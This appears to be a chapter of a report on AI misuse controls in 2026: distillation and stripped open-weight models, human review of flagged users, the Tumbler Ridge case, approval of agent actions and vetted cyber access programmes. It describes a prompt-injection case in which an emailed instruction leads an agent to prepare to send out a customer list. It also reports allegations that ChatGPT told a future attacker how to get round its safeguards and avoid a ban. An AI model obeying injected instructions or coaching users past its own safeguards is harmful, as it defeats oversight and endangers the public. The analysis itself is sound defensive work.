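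Outside researchers also complained that month about the lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic and the American agencies published their more detailed accusations in September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use.

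The ministry is right about the technique, but its argument doesn't address the false accounts and stolen cards. Moonshot's reply is also inconclusive, because a model with an original architecture can still be trained on another model's answers. The evidence that Chinese companies used Claude on a large scale seems strong, since several American companies and agencies reported it. How much this improved the Chinese models is much less certain. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in explaining its competitors' progress this way.

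### Making the answers less useful

A developer can also make distillation less useful to a copier without knowing who is doing it. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is often the most valuable material to copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second 71.8%. Showing customers only a summary therefore makes a copy noticeably worse, though still quite capable.

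Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, restricts what new accounts can do and blocks attempts to extract the original reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%. This evidence is early and can't include campaigns Anthropic hasn't noticed.

The measures can also block honest customers. According to 许, the classifier that blocks extraction wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could mean up to 1,000 mistakes in a million legitimate requests, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic also says it has given up significant revenue by turning distillers away.

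Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. One developer's defences therefore do much more to protect its own model than to stop such skills from spreading. In June 2026, Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation on this scale.

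### Do copies lack the original's safeguards?

A copy will probably be less safe than the original. Many of a closed model's safeguards, such as content filters, account bans and identity checks, are outside the model, so collecting its answers doesn't copy them. Someone who trains a copy mostly on answers to programming questions will also collect few refusals for it to imitate.

However, the distiller can add its own safety training and filters, so a copy's safety depends largely on what its maker does next. There is little direct evidence on this. In February Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards but also, less firmly, that they were unlikely to keep the original's. In September it said that the safeguards don't transfer. It published no test results either time. By October it was making a more careful claim, that companies had in practice released distilled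 models without equally strong protection.

A fair test would be to send the same harmful requests to the original, the suspected copy and an earlier model from the copy's developer. If the copy was less safe than the original but no less safe than the earlier model, the developer's general approach to safety would explain the gap better than distillation would.

Perhaps more importantly, Anthropic also found in its own research that distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. General reasoning seems to carry over from one field to another. If so, a developer can't prevent the spread of dangerous abilities just by having its model refuse dangerous questions. But Anthropic hasn't published figures for this effect, so its size is unclear.

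### Leaving dangerous material out

Some safeguards work whether or not anyone can trace a model. Researchers currently consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to strip from an open-weight model. A developer might, for example, use a classifier to find documents about making biological weapons and delete them before training begins. Refusal training teaches a model not to share what it knows, and an attacker can easily undo it. If the model never learned the information, the attacker would have to find suitable documents and train the model on them.

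Filtering can't help with models that are already public, and it doesn't stop a user from giving the model a dangerous document and asking for an explanation. It also works much better for some subjects than others. A developer could remove a small body of knowledge about dangerous viruses, but the skills needed to write malware are mostly those needed to write ordinary software. Scam letters are harder still to prevent this way, because writing them takes the same skill as writing persuasive business letters.

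Anthropic's claim about general reasoning suggests that removing the obvious documents from the training data may delay a dangerous ability without preventing it, because a model could still improve at the task by learning from unrelated examples.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a repair that needs no further training. They used a model that still had its safety training to calculate a small change to the weights, then added that change to other models made from the same base. A company can remove the change if it causes problems.

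The study tested 14 small models from the Llama and Qwen families, and some larger models, on 15 public benchmarks. The benchmarks covered four areas: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests and general ability.

On average, the eight modified Llama models scored 4.2 points below the official version across the four areas, and the repair recovered about 2.3 points, or 55% of the loss. For the Qwen models it recovered about 36%. The repair worked better for refusing harmful requests, where the Llama models had lost 4.9 points and gained about 8.5, which made them safer than the official version. It did little for their general ability, which had fallen by 9.5 points.

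The losses varied widely across the eight models. The raw version of Llama, from before its safety training, scored 17.5 points below the official version on refusing harmful requests. Without it, the average loss in that area falls from 4.9 points to 3.1. Another model was 6.2 points safer than the official version. A model that somebody had deliberately stripped of its safeguards had lost only 1.9 points, so a publisher's description of a model may be a poor guide to how it behaves.

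With the Qwen models, improving safety more often reduced general ability or made the models less willing to answer harmless requests. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the repair can resist a deliberate attack. Anyone who has the weights can remove it, so it protects a hospital that wants a safe model but won't stop someone from making the model unsafe on purpose.

The hospital would also need to know which base model its own model was built from, because each repair works only for models with the same base. If the publisher hadn't named the base, the hospital could use a provenance test to find it.

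### The dispute over open weights

Nobody can reliably keep safeguards on a public model, so some people argue that developers shouldn't publish the weights of their most capable models. They point out that a release is permanent. The operator of a closed model can fix a newly discovered weakness for everyone within hours, but people can keep using the old version of an open model for years. Misjudging a model's abilities is therefore much more serious if its weights are public.

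*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for openness, starting with access. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but a university in a poorer country can download a small one, adapt it to a local language and run it on ordinary servers. If the university had to use a foreign company's service instead, it would be sending its data abroad and could lose access at any time.

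Openness also helps research. Han and Takahashi could develop their repair only because they had the weights, and tests that compare models' weights also require access to them. Outside researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission, and the developer can't withdraw the model if the results are embarrassing.

The paper argues that restrictions could make misuse harder to see. People who can't get a model legally might turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unofficial copies, where nobody checks what they do. The paper cites chip smuggling and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people get round restrictions, but neither concerns open weights. The argument is also weaker when applied to misuse than to secrecy in general, because nobody can see what people do with an open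 model they run at home, with or without restrictions.

The paper correctly adds that closed models have a similar weakness, since researchers have removed safeguards from some of them through their developers' fine-tuning services. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and shut it down, while Meta can't do any of this with a copy of Llama on somebody's laptop.

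Restrictions in a single country would have limited effect. About half of new safety-stripped uploads are now based on Chinese models, so an American ban on releasing weights would not affect that half and might encourage people to switch to Qwen, a Chinese model family.

Much of the disagreement is about what a new model would add. Another small model that writes fluent letters gives a fraudster almost nothing, because hundreds of stripped models can already do this, but a university might find it very useful. The balance of risk and benefit is different for a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon when no public model can. A developer could test for this before release by removing the safeguards itself and measuring what the model can do. Delaying or withholding the weights makes sense when the stripped model is clearly more dangerous than what people can already download.

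### What tracing can still do after release

Tracing can show where action would have the most effect, though it can't take a stripped model away from somebody who already has it. By mapping copies and applications, researchers found that three accounts made half of the copies and that many applications install their models through one registry, Ollama. If Ollama stopped offering a stripped model by default, developers would have to find and install it themselves. This would deter some casual users, but not a determined criminal.

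With distillation, tracing is most useful while the copying is still going on. A developer that links thousands of accounts to one company can ban them together, warn other developers and give governments evidence for sanctions or a lawsuit. Once the company has trained its model, those steps may discourage further copying but won't undo what has already happened.

Copying and stripping can also be combined, which makes tracing much harder. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If that is right, an ability could pass from Claude to an open Qwen model, and then to a version of that model stripped of safeguards. A test of the weights could trace the stripped version back to Qwen, but not to Claude.

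Developers can also learn from tracing their earlier models. Suppose a company finds 40 stripped versions of its last release within a month, and several are already in hacking tools. It should assume that people will strip the next one just as quickly, and judge whether to publish the weights by what the model can do without any refusals.

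## What can human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

When people use a closed model instead of a stripped one, its operator can review what they do. Software does most of the reading, and people decide the difficult cases. "Human oversight" can mean this kind of review, or it can mean that a person approves or rejects what an AI agent is about to do. An agent is a model that can act by itself, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file.

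An account reviewer works for the provider, usually reads conversations afterwards and has to guess what a stranger intends. An approver, who usually owns the agent or works for its owner, judges whether an action is sensible before the agent takes it. Account review is a control on misuse, while approval mainly prevents mistakes and stops misuse only when the approver is not the person misusing the agent.

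### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with signs of violence in ChatGPT. A case can go through six steps:

1. Automated systems scan conversations and account behaviour. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that compare the hashes of files with those of known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any relevant earlier behaviour.
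3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, decides that the user has broken the rules or passes the case on for a closer look.
4. If the offence is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
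6. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Context matters a lot in the second step. A question about when a politician's office closes is harmless by itself, but a reviewer would read it differently if the user had spent the previous week writing about revenge.

A company can also warn its competitors, since a banned user can open an account with one of them in minutes. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Sharing a scammer's web address is easier than sharing a customer's name, because naming a customer discloses private information about someone who may be innocent.

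Some kinds of misuse take much less judgement to identify. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, between January and June 2026. That is about 700 a day, but it made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. They can use hashes to match images to known ones, but not to tell whether somebody is planning an attack.

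### One dangerous user in a million

Reviewers have to find a few dangerous people among a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose a service has a billion users and one in a million is planning serious harm. Its detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These figures are invented, and the detector is probably better than any real one.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
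|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | About 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 999,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is for real misuse. At five minutes each, reviewing the roughly one million flags would take more than 83,000 hours, or about a year's work for 49 people. If the same number arrived every month, the company would need about 590 reviewers.

The work would also be monotonous. At 12 flags an hour, a reviewer would see a real case about once every two weeks, and a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time. A company therefore can't judge its reviewers by their overall accuracy.

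A second human check removes most of the remaining false alarms but also misses some real cases. Suppose the first reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones. They send 891 dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones to the investigators. If the investigators have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently of the first reviewers, they end up with 802 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones. Almost 90% of the final cases are real, but the whole process has missed 198 of the 1,000 dangerous users, nearly all because of human decisions.

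The company could reduce the reviewers' work by making the detector flag fewer users. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users, reviewers would need only about 8,400 hours. But if it then caught just 80% of the dangerous users, the 200 it missed would not reach reviewers.

Measuring how many cases a real detector misses is also very hard. In the example, staff who read the chats of a million randomly chosen unflagged users would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten dangerous ones. A company can learn more by running test accounts that imitate dangerous users, or going back through the accounts of people the police later arrest.

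AI systems could do more of the reviewing, and OpenAI already uses reasoning models in the first step, but people still have to check their decisions. Bengio and colleagues warn of a similar problem inside AI companies in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and people may struggle to verify the result.

### What developers caught in 2026

The best public evidence of what reviewers can catch is developers' reports on the misuse they have stopped. These reports often show that a lot of misuse had already happened before developers banned the users responsible.

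The lone political hacker in Anthropic's September report had already taken about 140,000 records. The same report covers an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target American naval forces (Basu, 2026, *Anthropic report*) and hackers who used it to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*). Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Those models may have better safeguards, or misusers may have had less time and opportunity to use them.

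OpenAI's cases vary more in the damage they did. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a website of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

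Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October had got further. An Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026). A Russian group had set up a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI gave the Russian operation the second-highest rating on its six-point impact scale, the first time the company had disrupted an operation at that level.

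The Russian case also shows that an operation may use a model for only a small part of its work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mostly to write progress reports for a superior. OpenAI's investigators learned far more about the operation from those reports than they would have from a propaganda article. However, the reports may have exaggerated the operation's success, since the operators were trying to impress their boss.

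Scams are harder to recognise from the text alone. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI banned accounts whose owners had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a friendly message about golf from a network running "pig butchering" scams, in which criminals win somebody's trust and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment.

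These reports all cover only the misuse that developers noticed and chose to publish. They don't give the share of misuse that developers caught or the number of innocent users that developers banned. A longer report next year could mean more misuse, better detection or just more effort put into writing the report.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, the victims were five students and a teacher at the secondary school, and the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother at home. More than two dozen people were wounded, and the attacker also died.

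Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned the account but didn't contact the police, because they had found no "credible and imminent planning".

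TrustMeBro, a news summary site, repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

The software had found the account and people had read the messages. The dispute is about how much evidence a company should need before it calls the police. A high threshold protects people who write violent fiction or describe angry fantasies they will never act on. The reviewers didn't know what would happen eight months later, but neither did the employees who wanted to call the police. The police might also have known things about the attacker that OpenAI didn't, and could have considered them alongside the messages. Nobody can know whether a call in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

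The ban also failed. O'Leary acknowledged that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed it, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

In September, the magazine Mother Jones published more serious claims, describing conversations in which ChatGPT had allegedly advised the attacker on how to get round its safeguards. The article didn't describe its sources, according to the Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly gave tips on avoiding another ban. The Canadian government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions'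 about OpenAI*).

On 8 December, lawyers suing OpenAI filed an amended complaint in a federal court in California, alleging that the attacker had played out a school shooting dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT. If this is true, a reviewer who had seen the whole chat history would have had much stronger evidence than a few flagged messages.

### What OpenAI changed

In 2025, before the attack, OpenAI said that its reviewers could report users to the police if somebody posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. It has since lowered the threshold. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for reviewers to consider the risk imminent and credible. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

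She also wrote that OpenAI had started revising the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the attack. If so, the company could have used them to recheck accounts it had already banned. The letter doesn't mention doing this, although it would have taken fairly little work because reviewers had already identified the most worrying users. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at recognising banned users who return and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use.

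In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge and said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for publishing its community safety policy a few days later without mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent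 intent.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI published no earlier figure for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the new criteria made. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI referred at most about one in a million of them during the quarter. To judge whether that is too many or too few, outsiders would need to know how many cases investigators considered, how many referrals the police acted on and how many concerned people who were no danger to anyone. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular report in early 2027.

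### Approving what an agent does

Bengio and colleagues list human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The others include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and interruptibility, which means being able to stop it. Approval of risky actions usually works like this:

1. The agent's owner decides which actions it may take alone and which need permission.
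2. The agent proposes an action that needs permission, and the software pauses it.
3. A person sees what the agent wants to do and, ideally, why.
4. The person approves, changes or rejects the action.
5. The software records the decision.

A shop might let an agent refund up to £50 by itself but require a manager's approval for anything larger. If the agent handled 1,000 refunds a day and 20 were above £50, the manager would have time to look at each of those 20. If the shop required approval for all 1,000, the manager would have less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day and would probably start clicking "approve" without reading.

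Automation bias can affect people even when they have time to check the machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that warned of problems. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it failed to warn about, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

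Experts make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
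|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the scans when the machine's advice was wrong. A manager who approves refunds between other tasks is unlikely to do better. However, both experiments tested people who used a machine's advice to make their own decision, which isn't quite the same as approving an agent's action.

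Data on the use of AI agents suggests that approving their requests can become a habit. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. It also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% as users gained experience.

A 93% approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading, or that most of the agent's requests are reasonable. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, so some of them may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. A better test would be to mix in some harmful requests and count how many of them users approve. If a user approved six out of ten, the owner would know that the user's approvals meant little.

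People's responses also depend on how software asks. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, and fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious sites. Some of the gap between browsers may come from differences in their users, but the results show that people don't automatically click through every warning. Asking rarely and explaining the risk clearly should help with agents too.

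Another option is to have software approve routine actions. Anthropic built a classifier to do this for Claude Code. In its tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier may do better than a tired person, but it misses too many of these cases to be relied on for actions nobody can undo.

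Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants, so that a person can understand, overrule and stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Article 14 doesn't require chatbot providers to review their users' conversations. It was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that EU governments approved in June postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts and toys.

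### When the approver is the misuser

Requiring human approval does not stop a fraudster who runs an agent alone. If the agent asks whether it should send 10,000 scam letters, the fraudster will say yes. The agents in several of the hacking campaigns that Anthropic described already had human oversight, but it came from the criminals, who were still choosing the targets.

Human approval can stop misuse when an attacker controls what an AI agent tries to do but not the approval. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and a company's agent reads it and prepares to send the customer list to an unknown address. An employee who reads the approval request can reject it.

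A dishonest employee is harder to guard against. If the same employee instructs the agent and approves its payments, the approval provides no protection, so the company needs a second person to approve large payments. Banks used this rule long before AI. It fails if the two people work together or if the second always trusts the first.

A provider could also require its own staff to approve some actions, such as an agent scanning thousands of computers for weaknesses. That would stop some criminals, but a security company testing its own network might send the same request. Providers can reduce this problem by vetting users before giving them such abilities. None of this helps when the agent runs on an open-weight model, because whoever runs the agent can remove the approval step.

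### Privacy, wrongful bans and the reviewers themselves

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. In the example with a billion users, reviewers would read the private conversations of about a million harmless people. This would be a far greater intrusion than anything police currently request. In the first half of 2026, governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' accounts 146 times, plus 28 emergency requests.

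OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to users' information, work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. This reduces the risk of leaks, but users may still object to a stranger reading their conversations. Some may stop asking for help when they need it, or switch to an open model on their own computer, where nobody would notice a real threat. A provider can limit the intrusion by having people review only the most serious flags, but it would then miss more threats.

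Mistakenly referring a user to the police can do more damage than mistakenly banning them. The police may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of somebody in a mental health crisis who needed a doctor. OpenAI's looser referral criteria raise the chance of catching the next attacker, but also of making such mistakes. This is a strong reason to involve mental health experts in the decision and to publish how many referrals were mistaken.

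Wrongful bans are less dangerous but probably more common. If reviewers in the example banned 1% of the harmless people the software had flagged, 10,000 people would lose their accounts. Some would lose years of work or a tool they needed for their job. OpenAI lets users appeal, but this helps only if the company explains the ban clearly and somebody new looks at the case. When the evidence is weak, it makes sense to end the conversation or pause the account instead, because a mistake does less harm. However, a dangerous person who gets a warning may be more careful next time.

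Reviewing can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder after watching violent and abusive material. Chatbot reviewers mostly read text, but they too may spend whole days on threats and descriptions of abuse. Employers can limit the hours, blur images, offer counselling and let reviewers move to other work. Software can deal with known abuse images without anyone looking at them again, but a reviewer has to read a conversation closely to decide whether the person means an ambiguous threat.

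## Who should be given the riskiest abilities?

A criminal and a security company can send a model the same request. Some developers therefore use vetted access, which limits a model's riskiest abilities to users whose identity, employer and purpose the developer has checked.

Developers have mostly used vetted access for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that finding a security flaw takes the same reasoning as writing code to exploit it. Safeguards against attackers therefore also hinder defenders. When the security site AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code about a worm that targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's filters blocked the request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from all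 the leading models.

The abilities that those refusals restrict have grown quickly. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone with a suitable account can use Astra, but only approved customers get fewer refusals.

### Applying to Anthropic's programme

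Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. All of them include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the higher tiers relax more of the safeguards.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
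| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Suppose a small company that tests its clients' defences wants Red Team Access. The process would go as follows:

1. An administrator applies for the whole company, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also has to prove their own identity.
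2. The company describes its work and provides evidence. If it has no well-known accreditation, it must have been registered for at least a year, have public information about its services and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs a recent contract, test report or client reference.
3. The company confirms that it meets certain security requirements, including background checks on staff and devices that it controls.
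4. Anthropic reviews the application. It aims to take two weeks, but high demand is currently causing delays. If the company qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that in the meantime.
5. The administrator gives access to named members of the testing team. If the company goes over its limit of 75, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.
6. The company applies separately to use Claude for clients. Its own staff must run the model, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

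Anthropic keeps records of what members do to look for misuse, and it can reduce or withdraw access at any time. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a tester gets no extra help with virology. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. A vaccine researcher may need answers that Anthropic wouldn't give a stranger. But a mistake could be even more serious than in cybersecurity, because a new vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of abilities useful for biological and chemical misuse.

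### How OpenAI's programme differs

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for most security teams and reserves Daybreak Red for advanced work such as authorised attack tests. Red also includes models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What approval changes | Safeguards on the same set of models | Safeguards, and in Red also which models the customer can use |
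| What individuals can apply for | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs its own approval on top of Red |
| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Goes through a separate partner programme |
| If the application fails | The applicant can reapply after seven days | Some applicants get another attempt, but support staff can't explain or overrule the decision |

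Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what an individual can get. An independent researcher can use Anthropic's Mythos models with relaxed safeguards, but can't apply for OpenAI's cyber models. Blue reduces refusals on OpenAI's newest general models only if the user belongs to an organisation with Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the request itself must also use Red.

OpenAI also leaves the looser safeguards off by default. An administrator has to enable them, and users of its Codex programming tool then turn them on as needed. This keeps an employee's ordinary work under the normal safeguards, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over the account.

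### What the programmes have achieved

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of how many refusals its programme removes for advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%.

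Blue removes filters that block more routine defensive work. But an impostor with only Blue access would have gained almost no extra help with these advanced requests, so most of the risk depended on how well OpenAI checked organisations applying for Red.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the new model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla has released fixes.

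However, OpenAI seems to have done most of this work itself, and could have done so without admitting any customers. The evidence from customers is much weaker. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of intermittent effort, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

The companies' programme pages explain the rules in detail but don't give the number of applicants accepted, rejected or later removed. There is also little evidence on misuse by approved users. Mythos models were nearly absent from the misuse that Anthropic reported in September, which is mildly encouraging, but only selected organisations could use them at the time.

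OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected and told their owners to apply again. It hasn't said how many people were affected or whether any of them should have been refused.

### How much time does vetting buy?

Vetting gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so this head start is probably less than a year.

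Suppose the people who maintain the operating system with 400 flaws can fix ten a week, so they need 40 weeks. If attackers get a comparable open model after 12 months, every flaw will have a fix by then. If they get one after three months, the maintainers will have fixed about 130 flaws and about 270 will remain. Users also have to install the fixes, which can take months more.

So a head start helps little if developers can't fix flaws as fast as they are found. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A project that used to receive ten reports a month might now get over 110. Giving more people access to the models would make it harder for developers to keep up unless those people also sent in patches.

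The other main benefit is that misuse can be traced to a person. A professional tester who attacks a bank without permission could lose their job and go to prison, and the developer would know whom to report. But this requires good records. Anthropic does not keep the data of some organisations in the programme, which protects confidential work but leaves less evidence for an investigator.

### False names, stolen accounts and insiders

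Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or other official photo ID and may also require a live selfie. OpenAI also checks government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks will stop many casual impostors, but a well-funded group can get convincing documents or set up a company that looks real. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks won't prevent all misuse. They do slow an attempt down, since a new testing company must have been registered for a year and have two certified employees before it can use Anthropic's route for small firms.

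Stealing an account that has already passed the checks may be easier than passing them. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that Anthropic locked some users out of Claude in August 2026 because malware had copied their login sessions. Nothing suggests that the thieves got into vetted accounts, but the same kind of malware could infect a security researcher's computer.

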